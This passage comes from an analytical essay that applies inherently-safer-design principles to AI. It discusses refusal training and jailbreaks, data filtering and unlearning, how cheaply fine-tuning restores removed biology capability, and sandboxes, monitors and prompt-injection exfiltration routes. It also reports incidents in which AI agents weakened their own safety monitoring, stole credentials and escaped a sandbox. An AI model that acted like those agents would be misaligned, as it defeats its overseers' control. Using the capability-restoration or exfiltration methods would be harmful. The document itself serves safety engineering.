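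| Minimise | Fewer permissions, less money and less sensitive data within reach | Closely | Permissions combine, and skill has no unit like the tonne |
| Substitute | A narrow model in place of a general one | Closely, if the task is narrow | Customers often want the generality |
| Moderate | Read-only access, or a test copy in place of live data | Fairly closely | Many tasks require changes to the live data |
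| Simplify | Fewer tools, software components and cooperating agents | Partly | The model itself remains very hard to understand |
| Limit effects | Separate accounts and networks, so that a failure in one does not spread | Closely for actions, poorly for information | Anyone can copy an answer and pass it on |
| Tolerate errors | Actions that the owner can reverse | Partly | An attacker will look for the actions that nobody can reverse |

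Several of these rows could describe either removing a hazard or guarding against it. For example, a company that wants to limit how much a purchasing agent can lose could connect the agent to its main account and add a rule that blocks any payment above $500, or it could give the agent a prepaid account that holds $500. The rule is an active safeguard. It has to check each payment correctly, and it may not stop a hundred payments of $499. The prepaid account is more like a smaller tank, because the loss cannot exceed the balance even if no one detects a bad payment. It is inherently safer only if it isn't set to refill automatically.

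Permissions also combine to create hazards, as high pressure and toxicity do in Sultana and Haugen's index. An agent can leak confidential files only if it can both read them and send information out. Counting permissions would therefore understate the danger of giving one agent both.

Minimising a hazard has no obvious meaning when the hazard is a skill. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) counts a measure as inherent if it eliminates a hazard or reduces it until the consequences are tolerable. For a chemical tank, an engineer can calculate how far a cloud would travel if ten tonnes escaped, and how far if one tonne did. Nobody has a comparable formula for a model that knows half as much about pathogens, since the missing knowledge might be what an attacker needs or might be available in any library.

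Simplifying an AI system is difficult for a different reason. *Basic Design for Safety Principles* (Leveson, 2006), lecture notes by an MIT engineer who helped found the discipline of system safety, includes reducing "unknowns" as part of simplification and warns that computers make it easy to build dangerously complex systems. Engineers can remove tools from a system built around a large model and shorten the chain of software around the model, but most of the unknowns are inside the model.

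### Why refusal is a hard case

Developers train most general-purpose models to refuse dangerous requests. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. The resulting tendency to refuse is stored in the same parameters as everything else the model has learned, so there is no separate filter to switch off. This does not by itself make the model inherently safer.

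The model still has the capability. A user who finds the right wording, known as a jailbreak, can get an answer that the model would normally withhold. The user has not taught the model anything about weapons, so the knowledge must already have been in the model.

Hendershot's strong reactor vessel was similarly hard to classify, since it was part of the design but the pressure could still occur. Refusal has a weaker claim to being inherently safer than the vessel does. The vessel holds 120 pounds per square inch whatever caused the pressure, while a model that refuses has to recognise the request as dangerous and respond correctly each time. Refusal therefore functions as an active safeguard, more like a level switch than a vessel wall, even though nobody can identify a separate component that performs it.

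Feakins and colleagues similarly give human-feedback training as a case where some risk of jailbreaks and harmful output remains, and they recommend further guardrails. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) goes further and groups the method with software that developers add to adjust a finished model's output. That description is slightly unfair, because human-feedback training changes the model itself. But whether a hazard is absent depends on whether the capability comes back without being taught again, regardless of where the safeguard is located.

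### Where the comparison with chemicals breaks down

Farmers who bought carbaryl did not care whether it was made with methyl isocyanate, so a different manufacturing route could avoid the chemical. In AI, the dangerous capability is often the product itself. A company that pays for a model to find security flaws in its software is buying the same skill that an attacker would use. Petrol is also both the hazard and the product, but an engineer can at least keep less of it on the site. The third premise is therefore much easier to satisfy for a skill that few customers need, such as designing nerve agents, than for one that many need, such as programming.

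Skills also transfer between subjects, so a model that has learned general chemistry, laboratory practice and how to reason through a problem might work out part of a dangerous procedure that appeared nowhere in its training data. By contrast, expertise at a neighbouring chemical plant does not turn a tank of methylamine into methyl isocyanate. Experiments are needed to measure how much a model could work out, including ones in which developers filter dangerous documents out of the training data. The more general the model, the less a developer can infer about its abilities from what they left out of its training data.

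AI agents can alter their own safeguards, whereas a hazardous chemical such as cyclohexane can leak and explode but cannot change a plant's alarm settings. On October 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out other tasks, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

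Engineers rely on safeguards that fail independently. Hansson describes how designers arrange barriers in a chain and try to make each independent of the one before, so that if one fails the next is still intact. An AI agent that can reach two safeguards may disable both for the same reason, and the second then adds much less protection than its designers assumed. Gutfraind and Bier advise engineers to increasingly treat language models, including the one in their own system, as potential adversaries.

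The same fact strengthens the case for removing hazards. An agent cannot switch off the absence of a permission. It could try to obtain the permission, for example by finding a password or persuading an employee, so the fourth premise still needs a defence. But obtaining a new permission is usually harder than ignoring a rule about using one the agent already has.

### The objection from system safety

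System safety is the engineering discipline that studies how accidents arise from the interaction of machines, software, people and organisations. Its specialists object to the idea of a safe model. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's lessons from aviation and other fields to AI, beginning with her point that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A facial recognition system can identify people perfectly and still do harm if the police use it to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts for airlines are often wrong, yet flying is safe because pilots receive new measurements and know how to respond.

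Leveson defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to an accident in worst-case surroundings. By this definition, a capability alone is not a hazard. For example, a model that can write malicious software is not in a state that leads to an accident if it runs on a computer with no network and no users. In his 2025 paper, Dobbe concludes that AI models cannot be safe in isolation and that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, because making a system more general exposes it to more complex settings with their own hazards.

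A test of the model alone can miss a fault, as a case from American healthcare shows. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that helped decide which patients should receive extra care. Its developers used the cost of each patient's past treatment as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been explicitly worried about bias. A test of how accurately the model predicted costs could still have given a good result, because the fault was the choice to predict cost.

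The objection succeeds against anyone who certifies a model as safe without considering its surroundings. It is weaker against the claim that one system is inherently safer than another with respect to a named hazard, because that claim is a comparison and can include the surroundings. The first premise does need restating, because "the model can write malicious software" describes the hazard incompletely. A better description would include who can use the model and what it can access.

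System safety is also compatible with inherently safer design. Leveson's lecture notes tell designers to try first to eliminate hazards, then to make them less likely, then to control them, and finally to limit the damage. Designers could also have remedied the healthcare hazard at the concept stage by substitution, predicting a direct measure of illness instead of cost.

Dobbe's discussion of a fatal 2016 crash supports the same conclusion. A Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry that was crossing a Florida highway. American investigators found that the system could not identify the lorry and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe suggests either rebuilding the vision system so that it detects such predictable obstacles, or allowing its use only where its errors cannot create a hazard. The second option would make the system inherently safer without making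 the vision model any less fallible. For many safety-critical uses, he recommends building something simpler instead of using general-purpose AI, which again amounts to substitution.

Kroll and colleagues share the view that safety emerges from whole systems, and they criticise the field for treating benchmark scores, filters and model training as if these established safety. Yet they also write that designing a system so that "points of hazard do not exist" is better than controlling the risk afterwards, and that AI research pays too little attention to this. They would probably not accept a model's capability as the hazard, since they reject questions about risk "from AI" as such and want to study how risk arises in particular systems. Their position supports restricting what a system can do more than it supports removing knowledge from a model.

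The disagreement partly depends on who controls the surroundings. A hospital that installs a model can decide who uses it and for what. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control, and the worst plausible surroundings then include a skilled attacker with a powerful computer. Under Leveson's own definition, the hazard is then close to the capability, because the attacker controls almost everything else.

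### Inability arguments

The closest thing to a claim of inherent safety in current AI practice is the inability argument, which is the argument that a system cannot cause a particular harm, whatever it tries to do or a user asks of it. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have sketched one for cyberattacks. An inability argument forms part of a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks.

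In such an argument, the developer names the harm and lists the ways the system could cause it. For each way, the developer identifies a task the system would have to complete, such as finding an unknown flaw in well-defended software, and gives it tests that are no harder than the real task. If the system fails these tests even when skilled testers do their best to help it succeed, the developer concludes that it cannot cause the harm.

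This addresses the first two premises directly. The developer has to name a harm and the capability behind it, and has to show that the capability is absent. A model that merely refuses should not pass, because the testers are supposed to get around the refusal. (If they fail to, the argument will mistake a guarded hazard for an absent one.)

The other two premises need separate support. A model may be unable to carry out a cyberattack only because it is not very good at anything. In that case nobody has designed the hazard out, and the next, more capable version may well have it. A model's failure on a test also doesn't show how much more training it would need to acquire the skill. Feakins and colleagues point out that one influential framework for these safety cases applies to a specific "deployment window", so the conclusion covers a period of use and not the life of the model.

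More broadly, they complain that writers in the AI literature tend to call a system safe because its developer could not find problems at the time of release. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because test aircraft failed to crash. They also criticise one cyber argument for claiming from test results that the system "poses no risk" of a novel attack, without the reasoning needed to connect the two.

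Tests deserve more credit than this allows. Engineers understand why a wing holds, but nobody can yet derive a model's abilities from its design, so AI developers have to rely more on testing. But a developer who had deliberately kept a skill out of a model could offer both the model's failures on tests of that skill and a record of how the skill came to be missing. Feakins and colleagues doubt that such a record could ever be complete for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They write that the relevant knowledge comes from the pretraining data, and that there is too much of that data to design the capability out completely. They offer no experiment to support this claim, though experiments could test it.

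## Removing dangerous capabilities from a model

Feakins and colleagues doubted that a developer could design weapons knowledge out of a model, because there is too much pretraining data to control. Since 2025, several research groups have tested this by training models from scratch without the relevant text. These models lack the targeted skill and have most of the other skills they would otherwise have learned. But someone who has the missing text can often train the skill into the model for very little money.

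### Before, during or after training

A developer can intervene at three points. Before training, it can filter dangerous text out of the data. During training, it can use all the data but confine what the model learns from the dangerous text to a small set of parameters, then delete those parameters at the end. After training, it can try *unlearning*, which is further training aimed at destroying dangerous knowledge in the finished model.

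Unlearning takes the least compute of these methods because it works on an existing model. One common technique, RMU, trains the model until its internal activity on the dangerous subject resembles random noise, while keeping its activity on other subjects steady. Another, circuit breaking, pushes the activity on dangerous text in a direction unrelated to the original one. With either technique, the model stops giving useful answers on the dangerous subject.

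A model may fail to answer questions about a subject and still have the knowledge. A capability has been removed only if the model cannot regain it without being taught it again. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this almost directly in *Deep Ignorance*. They fine-tuned models treated with circuit breaking and models trained on filtered data, using Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. The circuit breaking soon stopped working, and those models could answer questions about such threats again. The filtered models did not improve. The articles could hardly have taught the subject to only one group, so the circuit-broken models must have had the knowledge all along.

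Unlearning of this kind is therefore an add-on safeguard, like training a model to refuse, whereas filtering the pretraining data keeps the model from learning the capability. Pretraining is like the concept stage of a design, because a hazard introduced then is hard to remove later.

### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* is the most detailed public test of filtering. Its researchers, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, wanted models that lacked knowledge of certain dual-use biology. They used fairly harmless knowledge as a stand-in for knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon.

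The filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of keywords, which a language model drew up from about 24,000 specialist documents. Documents containing at least two of the keywords go to a classifier, a small model that distinguishes text about the dangerous subject from text that only mentions a pathogen. More than nine in ten documents skip the classifier, so the filtering used less than 1% of the computing that training did.

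A developer can also skip the classifier and delete every document the keywords catch. Both of the main filtered models were trained on data filtered this way throughout pretraining, which removed 8.4% of the documents. They differed only in a short final phase on higher-quality text, where adding the classifier for one model roughly halved the number of documents removed. The main results therefore come mostly from the cruder, keyword-only filter.

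Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading and academic subjects other than biology. On questions about dangerous biology, they scored no better than chance when they rated each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better when they could see all the answers together, and on that version circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge more than filtering did. Multiple-choice tests can mislead. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, where random guessing scores 25%, so O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

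Anthropic's results were more modest. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. The unfiltered model had little harmful knowledge to lose, scoring 33.7% on a test where chance was again 25%. Filtering lowered the score to 30.8%, which removed a third of the model's margin over guessing. They found no significant loss in general knowledge, science, programming or prose, though the results for mathematics were noisier.

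Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's test score is a poor guide to how well it filters. The most accurate of their six classifiers took too much compute to run on every document, so they tried using it to recheck documents that a less demanding classifier had flagged. A model trained on the data filtered this way scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They attribute this to having tested the classifiers on artificial documents, which differ from real web pages.

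OpenAI also filtered the training data for its open-weight model gpt-oss, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to its documentation, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found one version of filtering ineffective for that model. The reason is hard to determine because developers often do not publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used to filter it. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive".

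Not every developer filters for weapons knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

The filters in *Deep Ignorance* and in Anthropic's experiments deleted whole documents, although an otherwise harmless page can contain one dangerous paragraph. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages. Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They chose medicine as the subject to remove because the models they could train, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too weak to show dangerous skills.

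Their most effective method replaced each medical token with a blank. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Prediction improves slowly with computing, so the factor of 7,000 reflects only a moderate loss of accuracy. But the token-filtered models also scored close to chance on questions from medical entrance and licensing exams. Their performance fell slightly in biology and not measurably in other subjects.

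A model that lacks dangerous knowledge might be worse at recognising a dangerous question, and so worse at refusing it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions. The model trained on text with words blanked out refused these questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Developers can therefore combine refusal training with filtering, though how well this works depends on how they filter.

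### Confining knowledge to parameters that can be deleted

Filtering has two drawbacks. The model learns from every dangerous document that the classifier misses, and a developer who wants versions with different skills has to train each one separately.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) mainly address the documents that filters miss. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved a small share of the parameters in every layer for biology. When training on articles labelled as biology, they updated only the reserved parameters. They switched these parameters off for some of the other articles so that the rest of the model would learn to work without them. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

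This method tolerates labelling mistakes because, once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled biology text also tends to change that part most. Shilov and colleagues tested this in a smaller model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled, and the rest of the model learned only as much from them as an ordinary model would from about one million. Had they only filtered out the labelled Spanish, the model would have learned from all 144 million in full. The method does reduce general skill, and the Wikipedia model needed 5–6% more computing to reach the same level on other subjects.

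In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Because each module can be kept or removed, one training run yields 16 versions of the model. Training a separate filtered model for each of just the five versions they compared would have taken five times as much computing.

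They also left half the training data unlabelled. With the modules removed, the model predicted text on the missing subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for a filtered model. Even 60% is high, perhaps because much of the text in a virology paper is ordinary scientific English. The measure shows which method removes more, but not what a person could still learn from the model.

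Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that the company, which collaborated on the work, has not used the method in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will. A company that switched off the virology module but kept it on its servers would still have the hazard, and a thief who copied the whole model would get the module too. Under the narrow definition, only the copy without the module is inherently safer.

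### What it costs to bring a skill back

All these researchers except Chen and colleagues tried to restore what they had removed by fine-tuning the model on the missing subject. The table shows how much text three of the groups used.

| Study | Knowledge removed | Method | Text used to restore it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | Unlearning (RMU) | 13 million tokens | Fully restored |
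| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | Filtering | 85–92 million tokens | Fully restored |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | Confinement | 92 million tokens | Fully restored |
| Roland and colleagues | Four subjects | Confinement | About 0.5 million tokens | Resisted about as well as filtering |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Dual-use biology | Filtering | 305 million tokens | Partly restored |

The studies used different models and subjects, so only the three rows from Shilov and colleagues are directly comparable. In their experiment, restoring the skill took about seven times as much text after filtering or confinement as after unlearning. The evidence for removable modules is weaker, because Roland and colleagues used about 1/600 as much text in their attack as O'Brien and colleagues did. Roland and colleagues expect that a larger attack would restore some of the skill, even in a filtered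 model.

*Deep Ignorance* tested its models against attacks of up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, or 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps, so filtering training data is considered the most durable safeguard known for open-weight models. But 305 million tokens is only about one part in 1,800 of the model's training data. *Deep Ignorance* says that this is not a large amount in absolute terms, and that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run many more.

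*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) measures how hard it is to restore a removed capability. A protein language model learns to fill in hidden parts of a protein's sequence, much as the model behind a chatbot learns to predict words. Biologists use these models to predict the effects of mutations, and developers usually publish the weights. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the proteins in a large database and others on the same database with viral proteins removed.

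Filtering removed more skill from the larger models. The correlation between predicted and actual effects of viral mutations, where 1 is perfect, rose by 0.196 from the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, but by only 0.071 for filtered models. The gains on non-viral proteins were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231. Most of the loss came from retroviruses, the family that the unfiltered models handled best. The loss was close to zero for some other families, but filtering can remove little skill where unfiltered models have little to begin with.

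Fine-tuning on the withheld proteins then restored nearly all of the lost capability. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100 processor, which cost between $47 and $79 at the team's price of $4 an hour. For a model about a fifth of the size, it cost around $15. These figures exclude the work of finding the sequences, most of which are public. Each model was trained only once, so the exact costs are uncertain, but they would have to be at least a hundred times higher before a small laboratory could not afford them.

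Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing. They are too confident in that figure, which covers only repeating one of the attacks that O'Brien and colleagues ran, about ten hours on one processor at $5 an hour. O'Brien makes clear in an online forum post, *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, that those attacks left the models well below the unfiltered one. Nobody has shown what full recovery would cost, though on the same assumptions another thousand steps would add only about $5.

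Filtering dangerous material out of the training data can be the most durable safeguard available and still be cheap to reverse. Most of the cost of training a model goes into language, general knowledge and reasoning, which the developer has already paid for, so an attacker only has to add the missing subject. If a safeguard only hides the subject, the model still knows it, and a little fine-tuning on almost anything may be enough to bring it back.

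The remaining obstacle for an attacker is the cost of the data. The dataset that O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. They suggest that good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require experts, and that dangerous material could be even harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how much of that effort an attacker would need. The protection therefore depends on how scarce the missing knowledge is, and is weakest when that knowledge is in a public database, as it is for proteins.

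Someone with the data can restore a model's capabilities with viral proteins using one processor for less than a day. That is a much weaker barrier than the new chemistry and equipment Union Carbide needed before it could make carbaryl with methyl isocyanate.

### Do larger models make removal easier or harder?

Three of the studies found that filtering removes more capability as models grow. Rathi and Radford found this in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, Maiwald and colleagues up to 3 billion, and Roland and colleagues up to 5 billion. This happens because an unfiltered model gets better at the subject as it grows, while a filtered one improves much less. Unlearning removes less as models grow. In Rathi and Radford's largest model, reversing RMU, an unlearning method, took about one-thirteenth as much text as reversing their best filter.

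The studies disagree about how model size affects recovery. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need less fine-tuning to recover, as a share of their pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues found that the share rises with size. Differences in the amount of training data may explain some of this conflict. Rathi and Radford gave their larger models more data, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same 315 billion tokens. If larger models need more text to recover, the share would rise when the training set is fixed, but fall when the training set grows faster than the text needed for recovery. This is only a possible explanation, because the models also learned from very different data.

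Studies also conflict on how accurate the filter must be. Shilov and colleagues argue that larger models need more accurate filters. They cite research in which about the same number of malicious documents could influence a model, regardless of the size of the model and its training set. If dangerous documents work the same way, a filter that misses one in a thousand of them will let more through as the training set grows, and eventually enough to influence the model.

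Rathi and Radford are more optimistic. They found that a poor classifier could filter well if set to delete anything doubtful, because a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what is left. They also found that small increases in a good classifier's error rate made filtering much less effective. They warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through.

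The leading models have far more than 6.9 billion parameters, so none of these experiments can establish whether filtering would work on them. The trend so far favours filtering, but the models tested were too weak to show whether a more capable model could infer what the filter removed.

### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked each question with and without the summary in the prompt. The filtered models lacked the facts themselves but did well when the prompt included the summary. Shilov and colleagues expect confinement to have the same weakness.

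Adding circuit breaking helped by making the models worse at using such passages. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it one of these passages.

This matters most for agents, which can search the web. A plant that stores no methyl isocyanate is not much safer if a tanker can deliver some at any time, and a search tool can likewise supply knowledge that the model lacks. A claim that a system lacks some dangerous knowledge therefore has to cover what the system can look up.

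O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could have found it without the model. That is a fair argument for a single fact, but it is less convincing when someone can find the papers and not understand them. The explanation is then the dangerous part, and a filtered model that can understand the papers can supply it.

### Which skills can be separated?

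Removing a dangerous skill makes a system inherently safer only if the system stays useful, which depends on whether the skill can be removed without removing useful ones. This works best for specialised facts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest the reason is that such facts are precise and come from a small share of the training documents, most of which a filter can find. The protein models fit this explanation. When Maiwald and colleagues withheld data on only some families of viruses, the model got worse mainly on those families and could not easily make up the loss from the remaining data.

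Filtering training data can remove a model's capabilities, but it works poorly for tendencies such as rudeness. Researchers who filtered out toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues think the difference arises because a model needs no particular knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request.

Casper and colleagues conclude from the published work that filtering a whole field of science or engineering out of the training data protects more durably than filtering out a niche topic. Developers of models trained on DNA and proteins still rely on filtering, including the makers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA. Wei, Siegel and Henderson discuss the weaknesses of filtering for such models in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*.

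Removing a whole field of knowledge from a model also removes useful abilities, and standard tests can miss the loss. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on school and college biology but left out virology and medical genetics, which overlap too much with the knowledge they were removing. This was sensible, because nobody could expect those scores to hold up, but it means that "no loss of general ability" does not cover virology, and a virologist would probably notice the gap at once. When Shilov and colleagues removed only the biology articles, their model became slightly worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science. These losses are probably acceptable for most users, but a vaccine laboratory would need a different model.

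General reasoning is harder to deal with. A reader who replied to O'Brien's forum post objected that a model with good physics and chemistry might work out how to build a bomb without having read about one. Traces of the answer would also remain in news reports, fiction and ordinary engineering texts. The only sure remedy would then be to remove the model's knowledge of physics and chemistry, or its ability to reason, which would leave a model nobody would want.

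The experiments do not answer this objection. The *Deep Ignorance* models were weaker than other models of their size and had not been trained as chatbots, so their failure to reconstruct the missing knowledge is weak evidence that a model that reasons well would also fail. As a partial answer, Rathi and Radford argue that a model working out a forbidden subject from scratch would have to reason about it at length, which would give a monitoring system much more to detect. This is a good argument for filtering, but it relies on an add-on safeguard and fails for open-weight models, whose users can turn the monitor off.

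Software security may be the hardest case of practical importance, because defenders and attackers need much the same skills. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question. O'Brien wants to know whether developers can remove offensive knowledge without harming a model's ordinary programming ability. He thinks it may be difficult, but says he once thought the same about biology.

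Roland and colleagues removed a cybersecurity module without damaging the rest of their model. However, they had trained the module on research papers, and they tested the removal by measuring how well the model predicted similar papers. A model that predicts such papers badly could still find a flaw in a program by using its knowledge of programming, which stayed in the shared part of the model. The researchers accept that there may be no way to separate a dangerous skill from a wanted one when the two overlap heavily.

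### Closed and open-weight models

The difficulty of restoring a removed capability matters mainly when the attacker has the weights. If a company keeps them on its own servers, outsiders cannot fine-tune the model unless the company sells that service or somebody steals a copy. The company can also screen questions and answers, watch for misuse and limit who may use the model, so filtering the training data is one defence among several. Filtering is still worth doing because a jailbreak cannot extract an answer the model never learned. It also strengthens the argument that a model is safe because it is unable to cause harm, since a model that fails a test even after fine-tuning on the subject probably lacks the skill rather than hiding it.

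Most of these other defences disappear when a model's weights are open. Users can delete the screening software, and Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight models specifically to disable their safeguards. Nearly all the protection left then comes from what the model never learned. Open-weight models therefore have the most to gain from filtering, although they are also the ones on which an attacker can reverse it.

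The developer of an open-weight model cannot correct a mistake in copies that people have already downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its closed model GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn the larger version of its open-weight model gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A filtered open-weight model also has to stay safe for as long as copies of it exist. If computing gets cheaper or somebody publishes the missing data, it becomes easier to recover the dangerous capabilities in every existing copy.

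## Restricting what an AI system can do

Unlike filtering, which changes what a model knows, action restriction changes only the system around the model. It is suited to preventing harms that require the system to do something, such as deleting a database or sending out a confidential file. It does not prevent harm from a dangerous answer that somebody reads and acts on.

### The worst-output test

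A restriction removes a hazard if the harmful action would still be impossible when the model produced the worst possible output, as if a skilled enemy who knew every detail of the system had written it. Such a restriction is inherent with respect to that action. One that relies on something or somebody catching the output is an add-on safeguard, however well it usually works.

The worst output an AI system could produce includes the most effective attack on the restriction itself. If a filter blocks deletion commands, for example, the worst output is a deletion command disguised to get past the filter.

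The table applies the test to six common restrictions. A credential is a password or key that gives access to a service, and a sandbox is a closed environment where an agent can run programs without reaching the rest of the computer.

| Restriction | What happens after the worst output | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tool | Nothing, unless another tool can do the same job | Inherent |
| Missing network connection | Nothing leaves the machine, except through the people who use it | Inherent |
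| Read-only credential | The agent can read everything the credential covers but change none of it | Inherent for changes, no help against leaks |
| Sandbox | The harmful program runs, and the walls have to hold | Passive |
| Monitor | The action goes ahead unless the monitor recognises it in time | Active |
| Permission prompt | The action goes ahead if the user clicks "yes" | Procedural |

The entries classed as inherent hold only if the agent has no other route to the same action. An agent without an email tool can still send mail if it can run programs on a computer connected to the internet. Agents do look for such routes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their intended tools were missing or broken. A developer who claims an action is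 impossible therefore has to trace every route to it.

A read-only credential does little to restrict an agent that can reach a more powerful one. On 19 July 2026, agents stole credentials belonging to OpenAI and tampered with its cloud systems, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026). A sandbox is a passive safeguard, like the dike around a tank, and it can also fail. In a separate incident the same day, agents exploited a flaw in the computer that confined them, left their sandboxed test environment and reached other connected systems.

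A sandbox can also allow harm without being breached. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox permits outgoing mail, an attacker's instruction can cause the AI system to send out sensitive data in a plausible email.

Software enforces every restriction in the table, and any software can have a flaw. For example, a service has to reject write requests that come with a read-only credential. But the service only has to check the credential, whereas a monitor has to judge whether the request is malicious, and an AI system can defeat that judgement with a clever output. The line between inherent and passive safety is less sharp here than it is for chemicals, because a tank that has been removed has no flaws to exploit.

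Security engineers have long followed the rule of least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions its task requires. It resembles Kletz's advice to keep stocks of hazardous materials small. The rule is harder to apply to a general-purpose agent, because its task is unknown until the user types a request, whereas engineers know an ordinary program's task when they write it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

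One remedy is to have the model choose the tools it needs for each request before it reads anything else, and to disable the rest. Attackers can still misuse the remaining tools, as Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) show in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. An assistant that tidies a user's files might need only two commands, one to find files and one to move them, but an attacker could have it use them to find sensitive files and put them on a public network drive.

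### An email assistant

Anyone who can email an AI assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the user's old messages and sends replies can try to misuse it. If a spam message contains instructions to forward the user's inbox to a stranger, the assistant may follow them, because the model receives the user's request and the spam message as a single stream of text and cannot reliably distinguish which instructions to follow. Security researchers call this attack *prompt injection*.

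Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision. The table shows how removing each property would affect the email assistant.

| Removed | Harm that disappears | Harm that remains | Task lost |
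|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers' messages | A stranger cannot plant instructions by email | A friend's hijacked account still can | Summarising or answering mail from anyone new |
| Private data | There are no old messages to leak | A stranger can make the assistant send spam | Replies that draw on earlier correspondence |
| Sending | The assistant cannot mail secrets out or write to the user's contacts | A stranger can distort the summaries | Replying without the user's involvement |

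For most people, the least inconvenient restriction is probably to remove the assistant's ability to send anything, because it can still write a draft for the user to send. But the designer has to close every outgoing route, and some are easy to miss because they don't require a sending tool. For example, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention chatbots that leak data through pictures. The model includes a picture in its answer whose web address contains the secret, and the program that displays the answer sends that address to the attacker's server when it loads the picture.

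Meta also accepts milder versions, such as an assistant that emails only trusted recipients or sends messages only after a person has checked them. If the software enforces a fixed list of recipients, the assistant cannot email the inbox to a stranger whatever it writes, though it could still ask a colleague to approve something dangerous. A human check is a procedural safeguard, and Meta warns that a user may confirm a request blindly. Meta writes that its rule reduces the severity of the risk "deterministically", which is true of the fixed list but not of the human check.

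The designer can also reduce a property without removing it. Giving the assistant only the last month's mail is minimising, and replacing free-form replies with a few standard ones is substitution. These changes reduce how much could leak or make the assistant less capable, and a designer could reasonably make both even if the assistant can still send mail.

### Designs that keep strangers' text away from decisions

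Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they ask what useful agents people can build by accepting some limits. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. This is close to the worst-output test.

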